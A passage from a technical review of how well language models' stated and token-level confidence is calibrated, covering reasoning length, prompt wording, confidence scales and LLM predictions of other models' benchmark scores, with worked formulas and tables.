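Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right and states 80% confidence every time. With more reasoning, it gets 60 right and states 95% for the right answers and 87% for the wrong ones. On the 40 questions it gets wrong both times, ECE rises from 0.80 to 0.87, but over all 100 questions ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.38 and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1.

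Mei and colleagues' results across all questions are mixed. Averaged over the two models, more reasoning raised accuracy on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions that models often get wrong, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose more than accuracy did. When a model never learned a fact, more reasoning can't supply it but can produce more text supporting a guess.

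Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on statements from United Nations climate reports that scientists had labelled with their confidence, from low to very high. The models had to guess the label, which was hidden. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew, it chose higher labels and its guesses became less accurate. Even at its best budget, it was right 45% of the time, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without reasoning.

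This task concerns the strength of scientific evidence, so we can learn little from it about a model's confidence in its own answers. It is closer to the "confidence" requested in some three-part prompts. With web search, accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning, but the labels are printed in public reports, so the models may have looked them up.

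The more recent *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) makes the stronger claim that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but its evidence is weaker, coming mainly from 47 trick questions and a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports that this model's ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, but also that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be true, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

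### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Yoon and colleagues and Podolak and Verma compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared a lot of reasoning with a little. Most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens. When Yoon and colleagues forced a model to reason past its normal stopping point, its calibration did not reliably improve. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a similar plateau for GPT-5, whose Brier score was 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

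Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on the score used. On factual questions, Podolak and Verma found that it improved AUROC, while Mei and colleagues found that it worsened ECE. A model could produce both results by raising its confidence on all answers, but more on the right ones.

Podolak and Verma's model became less confident in its wrong answers, while o3-mini became more confident in its wrong answers. This may be partly because Podolak and Verma averaged over whichever answers were wrong at each budget, while Mei and colleagues followed a fixed set of questions. The models also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

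Asking for step-by-step reasoning has a different effect from using a model trained to reason. Mei and colleagues tried four prompts on reasoning models, ranging from a simple request for an answer and a confidence to instructions to rate each step. The choice of prompt hardly changed accuracy or calibration, probably because these models reason anyway. For ordinary models, the trivia experiments suggest that asking for reasoning does little to improve calibration unless the reasoning includes alternatives.

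Some of the evidence that reasoning harms calibration concerns token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that can read images and found that reasoning worsened the ECE of a token-probability measure in most cases. For one model on visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.20. In the same tests, agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. The two measures probably differ because a model that has written "so the answer is 42" in its reasoning will then give 42 as its answer with near certainty, whether or not it is right, while other samples can still reach different answers.

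### Ranges around amounts

Questions about capability often ask for an amount, so tests that ask for ranges are closer to a three-part prompt than trivia tests are. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a 95% range for each. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning settings made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve coverage or accuracy across the reasoning models as a whole.

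The effect differed by model. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at the low setting to 39% at the medium one, then barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16% to 21%, but this may not mean it got worse, because at the low setting it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be easier.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found more benefit from reasoning. Its 1,000 questions ask for 90% ranges for numbers that news articles later reported, such as the size of a silver shortage. Coverage at each reasoning setting was as follows:

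| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | not available | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 78% | 76% |

Only the gain for Opus is clearly larger than chance variation would produce. To check that models weren't simply giving wider ranges, the researchers also used an interval score. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true value $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

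$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\;0,\;x-u),$$

and lower is better. For a 90% range, each point by which the value falls outside costs as much as 20 points of width. If the true value is 80, a range from 60 to 75 scores 15 + 20 × 5 = 115, and a range from 50 to 82 scores 32. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms so that very large quantities don't dominate. Between the low and high settings it improved for both Claude models and Gemini, and hardly changed for GPT-5.1.

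One study asked for health statistics, which a model has to recall or infer from related facts, while the other asked for forecasts, which require combining a trend with possible changes. Reasoning may help more with forecasts, although no experiment has compared the two directly. Even at the high setting, every model's ranges missed the true value far more often than the stated 10% of the time.

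### Does the written reasoning produce the number?

If a model reasons and then states 70%, the reasoning presumably led to that number. The editing experiment supports this to some extent, because removing alternatives from the text changed the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also examines the activations of a reasoning model, Magistral Small. The model reasoned and answered, then stated its confidence without further reasoning. Its activations predicted the stated confidence increasingly well as the reasoning progressed, and best at the last token. Disrupting the activations just after the answer changed the stated confidence in the ordinary model Gemma but had no clear effect in Magistral, possibly because the reasoning text held the information in many places.

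A model's stated confidence can depend on its reasoning without being a conclusion from it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model produces its confidence together with its rationale, without separately examining the answer. A confident argument would then lead to a high number simply because a high number is consistent with the argument.

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, searched the reasoning of seven models for phrases associated with high or low token confidence. Oddly, the high-confidence phrases included "maybe" and "perhaps". When the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, ECE fell in six of the seven models. But telling the models to use those same phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven. Adding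 an instruction may therefore matter as much as which phrases the models use.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only then told them they could either show each answer to a user or withdraw it. In four ordinary models, confidence ratings on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Some of this is unsurprising, since the same model made both judgements about the same answer. But in the ordinary models, the part of stated confidence that token confidence could not explain still predicted the decision and hardly predicted correctness.

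Reasoning that argues for one side could raise a model's stated confidence without improving its answer, if that confidence partly measures commitment to the answer. Mei and colleagues tested a possible remedy, in which a fresh copy of the model reads the reasoning and rates the answer. A neutral request slightly worsened average ECE. Telling the copy to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its reasoning.

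These results favour asking for rival answers and reasons the estimate could be wrong over asking for a justification. The SaferAI prompt, which asks for low and high values before the estimate, comes closer to this than a bare "explain your reasoning". When a question has no answer key, such as what share of a job AI can do, researchers can't calculate accuracy or AUROC, so they can't tell whether reasoning made the estimate better or just more persuasive. They can still ask for the number several times with reasoning and several times without, and report how much it changes.

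## Experiments that change the wording, the scale or the context

A model can give the same answer to the same question but report different levels of confidence, depending on whether researchers ask for a probability from 0 to 1 or a rating out of 10. Several experiments measure how large such differences are by keeping the question, and often the answer, fixed.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

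*Calibration Is Not Enough* evaluates a model's confidence with three scores, all of which should be high. Robustness is high if the model's confidence in an answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Stability is high if confidence stays the same across answers that mean the same thing, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest". Sensitivity is high if confidence differs between answers with different meanings. None of the three requires an answer key, so researchers could also use them on estimates that nobody can check.

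Suppose a model gives equivalent answers to question $i$ under $M$ versions of a prompt, with confidences $c_{i1}$ to $c_{iM}$. Over $N$ questions, robustness is

$$R = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}(c_{i1},\ldots,c_{iM}),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. If four versions produce 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, the standard deviation is 5 points and the robustness is 0.95.

The researchers tested 11 models on short factual questions. They first reworded the request for an answer in ten ways, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question". In a separate test, they changed only the request for confidence, using seven prompts.

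| What the prompt asks for | Scale |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Probability | 0% to 100% |
| Probability | 0 to 10 |
| Confidence | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Certainty | 0 to 10 |
| Likelihood | One of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain" |
| Likelihood | The same phrases as lettered options |

Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.986 when the answer request changed and 0.913 when the confidence request changed. These scores correspond to typical standard deviations of 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points. If half the prompts produced a confidence of 80% and the other half 97%, the standard deviation would be close to 8.7 points.

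Some of this variation comes from the design of the prompts. The researchers convert each phrase to a fixed number, and "Almost Certain" becomes 95%, so an answer of 99% would drop 4 points if the model had to use phrases. The "certainty" prompt was meant to change only the word, but as printed it also changes the scale. Asking for a probability between 0 and 10 is also odd, because probabilities stop at 1. If a model replied 0.9 to mean 90%, dividing by 10 would turn that into 9%.

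A model can also score high on robustness without giving useful numbers, since one that always writes 95% is perfectly robust. The sensitivity scores suggest that many models come close to giving the same number every time. Stated confidence typically differed by only 3 to 8 points more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 3.3 70B achieved perfect sensitivity by giving 100% confidence to "Convex" and 0% to the correct answer, "Concave".

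Averages can also hide large swings in confidence on single questions. One question asked for the element with the symbol Ti, but wrongly gave titanium's atomic number, 22, as its atomic weight. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten answer prompts, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five. The model may have reacted to the mistake only some of the time.

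### The same answers with a different text before them

Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token confidence depends on how researchers measure both. Kim and Kang tested how much one measurement choice matters, the text that precedes an answer when its token confidence is calculated. The experiment works as follows:

1. A model receives a question with a request for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. It writes both.
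2. The researchers mark the guess right or wrong. The guess, the stated probability and the mark then stay fixed.
3. They place the same guess after a chosen text and calculate the probability the model assigns to each token of the guess. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the token confidence.
4. They repeat step 3 with a different text.

In the bare context, the text is just the question and the label "Answer:". In the original context, it is the full prompt that produced the guess, followed by the label "Guess:". For either context $X$, the gap between the two kinds of confidence is

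$$g_X=\mathrm{ECE}(\text{stated})-\mathrm{ECE}(\text{token in }X),$$

so a positive gap means that token confidence is better calibrated. Stated confidence is the same in both contexts and cancels out when we subtract one gap from the other:

$$g_{\text{original}}-g_{\text{bare}}=\mathrm{ECE}(\text{token in bare})-\mathrm{ECE}(\text{token in original}).$$

Kim and Kang ran this on 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets. The absolute gap averaged 0.304 in the bare context. Moving to the original context shifted the gap by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself. In eight of the 20 combinations, the other method became the better calibrated one, and in all eight the difference was statistically clear in both contexts.

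The mean ECE of token confidence was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and the original one (0.308), because large improvements in some combinations offset large losses in others. Average token confidence rose from 15% in the bare context to 73% in the original one, which is much closer to the accuracy of a model that gets 70% of its answers right but further from that of a model that gets 30% right. This would explain why the original context gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

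The context also changed which answers had higher token confidence. The average AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.57 in the bare context to 0.76 in the original one, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. Stated confidence was therefore usually better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in the bare context, but usually worse in the original one.

The researchers added the parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which was responsible. With the label "Answer:" in place, an instruction to give only a short guess raised average token confidence from 19% to 56% and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72. The rest of the prompt, including the request for a probability, had much less effect. The instruction probably matters because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even if it is correct.

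Other measurement choices also moved the gap:

| What the researchers changed | Average change in the ECE gap |
|---|---|
| The text before the answer | 0.287 |
| The marking rule, from a lenient match to an exact match | 0.181 |
| The token measure, from the whole answer to its first token | 0.054 |
| The method of estimating ECE | 0.027 or less |

The last three figures are for token confidence in the bare context. In the original context, the marking rule changed the gap by only 0.005. For multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, changing the context shifted the gap by 0.057 or less in four of the five models. The large effect therefore seems to occur mainly in free-text answers, where the wording of the prompt affects the wording of the answer.

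Kim and Kang kept stated confidence fixed in this experiment, so it can't show whether stated confidence is steady. They tested that separately by supplying an answer and having the model write only the probability. On trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative, although both were correct. Confidence was only 6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs it was lower.

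The models also gave their own wrong answers 4 points more confidence than wrong answers from other models. The models were not told who wrote each answer, so the difference may reflect agreement with the content rather than recognition of their own answers.

### Favourite numbers

When asked for a number from 0 to 100, models use very few of the available values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. Across the whole set, the model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half its replies were 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies clustered in the same way, and so did replies on a scale from 0 to 9.

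*Rescaling confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026) directly tests the effect of the scale. The researchers ask models for a whole number between a lower limit, which always means "no confidence at all", and an upper limit, which always means "absolute certainty". This lets them change the limits without changing the wording. On the standard scale, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies.

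Clustering on certain numbers can make a model's answers differ between two scales even if its judgement is the same. A model that usually writes 95 on a scale to 100 has to choose 9 or 10 on a whole-number scale to 10, which convert to 90% and 100%.

Clustering also limits how finely a user can set a confidence cut-off. In the film-review test, discarding the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to discard 39.7%, because there were no stated values between those two cut-offs.

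Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest using the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits the model wrote. For a two-digit percentage, the new estimate is

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

If a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the second digit a 100% probability of being 5, the estimate is (0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 80) + 5 = 92. This formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent. In the film-review test, it produced 630 distinct values, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels.

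The extra detail barely improved the numbers as probabilities. Averaged over four classification tasks, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't return.

### Replies without a usable number

Changing the wording sometimes leaves the researcher with no number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote five versions of each question prompt, then sent a follow-up message asking the model for its confidence as either a decimal or a percentage. A program extracted the number from each reply.

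When Mistral-7B judged the sentiment of film reviews and then had to give a decimal, the share of replies with a usable number depended on how the sentiment question was asked. The share was 0.2% with a plain instruction, 94% when the instruction came in a different order or followed three worked examples, and 99% with no explicit instruction. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the share for the plain instruction from 0.2% to 32%.

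One possible cause is that the model kept following an earlier instruction when it answered the follow-up. The plain instruction for the reasoning questions was to answer "with only the letter of the correct option". The researchers also limited the confidence reply to eight tokens, so any introductory words could have used up the space.

One prompt failed almost completely, which is easy to miss because the average over these four versions is 72%. Missing replies can also bias the result, because the replies that contain a number may come from easier questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left out any combination of model, questions and prompt with fewer than 80% usable replies.

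Among the combinations that passed, the main finding was much the same whether models gave decimals or percentages. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the five main models were overconfident by 60 to 78 points when they gave decimals. With percentages, overconfidence changed by less than 10 points for four of the five. Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32, but only one version of its prompt had enough usable replies in percentages.

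The program that marks the answers can also fail. On a set of science questions, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning but marked only the first character of each reply, so a reply that began "Let's consider" was marked wrong even if its conclusion was correct. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Marking the same replies with a better program raised it to 76%. Under the faulty marking, a model that stated 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have looked overconfident by 66 points.

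### High correlation with a different level

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual questions, provides the best evidence that wording matters little. For 100 of the questions, Kale compared two instructions, one to rate confidence in the answer between 0 and 1 and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

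The correlation of about 0.86 is good evidence that the two wordings rank questions in much the same way. But the wordings are very similar and use the same scale, so this was an easy test. Kale also doesn't report how well the scores correlate when the model sees the same wording twice. If that correlation were also about 0.86, all the disagreement between the two wordings could be due to chance.

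Correlation also leaves out differences in level. For two sets of scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Each score counts only as a distance from the average for its own prompt. Subtracting 15 points from every score in one set would therefore leave the correlation unchanged. Here is an invented example in which a model estimates its chance of completing five tasks under two prompts:

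| Task | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| Average | 70% | 55% |

The correlation is 0.87, within the range Kale found, but the averages differ by 15 points. If the model completes three of the five tasks, it was overconfident by 10 points under prompt A and underconfident by 5 under prompt B. A manager who assigns the model every task rated at 60% or more would assign four under prompt A and two under prompt B. Someone who only wanted to know which tasks to try first would choose a similar order under either prompt.

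Kale also made a larger change to the context by giving the models web search. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for GPT-5 and from 73% to 87% for Claude, but ECE got worse, rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if GPT-5 gets 9% of answers wrong, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.09 to its ECE. Either the models were also underconfident about many correct answers, or the calibration and accuracy figures cover different sets of questions. The result is a reason to test confidence separately with and without search, but it is weak evidence about the direction of the change.

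### Which changes matter most, and for which models

Rewording the request for an answer usually has little effect on stated confidence, while changing the request for confidence has more. The standard deviation across the seven confidence prompts was 8.7 points, roughly comparable to the average difference of 18 points that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between a model's confidence in its own answers and in the same answers from a user. The text before the answer can affect token confidence more than anything else does. Changes that stop a model from giving a readable number can make the other comparisons meaningless.

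Larger models' stated confidence seems somewhat steadier when the request for it changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, stated confidence generally became more robust as open models grew, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble with lettered phrases. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because its robustness to reworded answer prompts was 0.962, below the average for all the models. But its confidence also differed more between answers with different meanings, and a model whose numbers vary more can lose more robustness than one that nearly always writes 95%.

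Token confidence was no steadier in larger models. When Kim and Kang repeated their test on models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, changing the context shifted the gap by 0.31 to 0.36 on average, slightly more than in the smaller models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between size and steadiness among ten models, but they measured changes in accuracy rather than confidence, and ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

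None of these experiments shows how much wording changes the confidence stated by the strongest current models. They also use questions with definite answers. A question about what share of a job AI can do is more open to interpretation, so rewording it may change the quantity the model estimates as well as the number it gives.

### What to report

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for studies that compare stated and token confidence. They recommend reporting

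- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer,
- confirmation that the token confidence and the right-or-wrong mark refer to the model's own answer,
- the full text before the answer when token confidence is calculated, and where the answer starts,
- how the token probabilities are combined,
- the marking rule and the answer format,
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE,
- the method of estimating ECE and its bins,
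- the statistical uncertainty of the difference between the two methods, and
- the source and exact spelling of any answer supplied to the model.

Karmakar and Chatterjee add the share of usable replies for each prompt and the rule for marking answers. They also recommend keeping every full reply, so others can mark it again, and testing any claim about stated confidence with at least two ways of asking.

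Several of these items don't apply to an estimate that nobody can check, because it can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers should still report the exact prompt, including any system message and the order of the requested items, and the scale with the meaning of its endpoints. They should also give the model version, its reasoning setting and tools, the number of repeated runs, and the rule for converting phrases to numbers. If they used two wordings, they should report the average for each as well as the correlation.

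The same details matter when people use a model's confidence to decide whether someone should check its work. An 80% cut-off chosen with one prompt may send far too many or too few cases for review with another, so users have to choose the cut-off with the prompt they will use.

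## Predictions of other models' test scores, checked against results

A language model can also predict another model's score on a benchmark. This comes closer to judging capability than rating confidence in an answer does, and researchers can check the prediction against the published score. The error depends mostly on whether the prompt only describes the test or also includes other AI systems' scores on it.

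### Predicting from a description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* tests predictions of 2,290 scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o achieved in published research. For each score, GPT-5-mini read the relevant papers and wrote an anonymised description that left out the results. GPT-5 and the other estimators made their predictions from that description. The average errors, in points, were as follows.

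| Estimator | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average score | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Average score of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 22.9 | 22.5 |

GPT-5's error is about a third smaller than the error from always guessing the average. It is still large, since GPT-5 would typically predict 55 or 85 for a test with a true score of 70. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's error by less than a point and Qwen3's by about 3 points. Without reasoning, Qwen3 did no better overall than always guessing the average.

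The correlation between GPT-5's predictions and the actual scores was 0.69 for the older papers and 0.62 for the newer ones. The second figure is odd because the paper also splits the 2025 records by subject, by tested model and in other ways, and every subset has a correlation above 0.62. The figures may come from different runs.

GPT-5 may be better at ordering tests by difficulty than at predicting scores. In one example from the paper, GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the word puzzles that callers to a radio show answer live and 14% of the show's weekly take-home puzzles. GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%. GPT-5 got the order right, but its second prediction was more than twice the true score. The order was also easy to predict, because the live puzzles were described to GPT-5 as easier than the take-home ones.

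GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 86% on a multiple-choice exam with five answer options per question, 70% with ten, and 60% with 25. It makes sense that the predicted scores fall as options are added. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on the ten-option version, but the other versions don't exist, so nobody has checked the predicted differences between them. A test designer could still use such estimates to rule out a version that is probably too easy.

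The descriptions may also contain more information than the researchers intended. GPT-5-mini was given the true score when it wrote each one, so that it could find the right experiment in the paper. An inspection of 30 descriptions found no dataset names or results, but it could have missed a subtler effect, such as a longer list of difficulties for a test with a low score.

Any such hints were too subtle to help people much. The researchers gave the same kind of descriptions to six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language models or machine learning, and each predicted 20 scores. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average and 13.6 for GPT-5. The pilot was small, and people had two or three minutes per prediction and could not look anything up. Each person worked alone on a separate set, so the result doesn't show how accurate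 a group's averaged predictions would be.

### Memory and confidence

GPT-5 might have seen some of these results in its training data, so the researchers compared papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The error was almost the same in both groups. This doesn't completely rule out that GPT-5 remembered some results, because a 2025 paper can repeat an older one. But its error was only slightly higher on datasets that were new in the 2025 papers (15.1 points) than on established ones (14.7).

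For a stricter check, the researchers collected 79 results from papers released in September 2025 and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines could index the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. Memorised scores therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's advantage.

Search creates a similar problem. When GPT-5 used its built-in web search on the main dataset, it often found the papers that contained the answers. The researchers replaced the built-in search with a tool that excluded those papers. GPT-5's error then fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points, and Qwen3's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. Most of the papers the tool returned were only moderately relevant, so reading more papers did not necessarily give the models better evidence.

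GPT-5's predictions were somewhat more accurate when it stated higher confidence. The average error generally fell as the researchers raised the minimum confidence for including a prediction, reaching 9.9 points at a high threshold. In the September test, the 23 predictions with confidence above 50% had an average error of 9.3 points.

A user could therefore give more weight to the confident predictions, but their smaller error doesn't show that GPT-5's confidence depended on the quality of its reasoning. GPT-5 may have given high confidence mainly for tests whose scores vary little, where a constant guess would also have a small error. The researchers would have to report the constant guess's error on the same confident subset to separate these explanations.

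### Hiding one score at a time

The prompt in the experiments by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, contains much more evidence. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts make independent estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The method is meant for quantities that nobody can measure, and for some of those Lorenz and Fritz compare the results with human experts' estimates. They also test it on three security benchmarks with published scores:

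- Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions and scores for 20 AI agents (models with software that lets them run commands).
- CyberGym has 1,507 known software flaws, for which an agent must write a working demonstration of the attack, and scores for 23 agents.
- BountyBench uses real software systems and has ten agents, each with separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

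The test is called leave-one-out prediction. On Cybench and CyberGym it works like this:

1. The researchers remove one agent's score from the list.
2. They show the estimator the other agents' scores, along with descriptions of the benchmark and the agents.
3. The estimator predicts the missing score five times, each time in the role of a different security expert, and the researchers average the predictions.
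4. They put the score back and remove the next one.

On BountyBench, the researchers hide one of the 30 scores, so the estimator still has the same agent's scores on the other two kinds of task. The benchmark tests use a single round, so the simulated experts never see each other's answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the correlation between predicted and actual scores in brackets.

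| Estimator | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 (0.97) | 4.5 (0.97) | 5.6 (0.91) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 (0.95) | 4.9 (0.98) | 4.9 (0.93) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 (0.96) | 4.0 (0.98) | 5.8 (0.92) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 (0.94) | 10.8 (0.74) | 6.0 (0.86) |
| Average of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had between half and about three-quarters less error than the simple average, a bigger improvement than GPT-5 achieved from descriptions alone. Llama 4 Maverick did badly on Cybench, possibly because it was the only estimator without extended reasoning, but it also differs from the others in many other ways.

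The BountyBench correlations overstate how well the language models predict scores, because some kinds of task are much harder than others. No agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, while patching scores ranged from 25% to 90%. Predicting the average score for each kind of task is therefore enough to get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the language models' correlation averaged only 0.71.

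### Withholding the names

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with less information to find out what evidence the estimators rely on. When they withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the scores, the average correlation of the two main estimators fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each kind of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Restoring the agents' identities recovered most of the lost correlation, while a description of the benchmark made little difference.

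The negative correlations are less strange than they seem. Suppose an estimator always predicts the average of the visible scores. If $S$ is the sum of all $n$ scores and $x_i$ is the hidden one, the prediction is

$$\hat x_i=\frac{S-x_i}{n-1}.$$

Hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, and hiding a low score raises it. Predicting each hidden score as the average of the rest therefore gives a correlation of exactly −1 with the true scores, even though each prediction is a sensible guess. A real estimator that partly follows this strategy will also tend towards a negative correlation.

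The loss of signal was almost inevitable, because the anonymous list doesn't show which agent is missing. Including the names restores the signal, which is more informative because it means the estimators must be using some idea of how strong each agent is compared with the others.

Some of that idea may come from the prompt. The Cybench description of Claude 4 Opus includes the phrase "Higher success rate suggests substantially improved autonomous cybersecurity reasoning," and the description of Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions its lower success. These hints can't explain every result, because four of the Cybench agents, including the two with the highest scores, had no description.

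The estimators could also have memorised the scores. Lorenz and Fritz checked this by asking for each agent's Cybench score without showing any other scores or descriptions. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. For agents whose results came out after the estimator's knowledge cutoff, the main test's errors were slightly higher, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, but the increases could be due to chance.

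This check also gives the clearest measure of how much the evidence in the prompt matters. When GPT-5.1 had only its own knowledge of the agents and the benchmark, its average error was 19 points, barely better than the simple average's 20. Adding the other agents' scores and the descriptions to the prompt cut its error by about three-quarters. GPT-5's 15-point error on EvalCast is much less directly comparable with the errors of 4 to 6 points here, because the tests, the tested models and the spread of scores all differ.

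### Ranges that miss too often

The estimators also gave a lowest and highest plausible score with each prediction. These ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that the ranges are not calibrated intervals, and someone who treated them as 90% ranges would have overestimated how often they contained the true score.

The average prediction was well calibrated. Expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks per score, even a perfectly calibrated estimator could have errors that large by chance. On CyberGym, where each score is based on 1,507 tasks, chance would rarely produce an error above 0.6 points, so the small miscalibration there is real.

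Ranges that are well calibrated on average can still be unsafe to use, because opposite errors can cancel out. In a risk model, the upper end of the range may matter more than the best estimate, because it indicates how capable a system could plausibly be. An upper limit that the true score often exceeds would give false reassurance.

### Judging capability or filling a gap?

Much of the accuracy in leave-one-out prediction may come from interpolation, or estimating a missing value from known values around it. Four of the CyberGym agents use GPT-4.1 with different software and scored 9.4%, 9.0%, 7.4% and 7.2%, so the average of any three is within 1.6 points of the fourth. On Cybench, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus both scored 38%, so either score predicts the other exactly.

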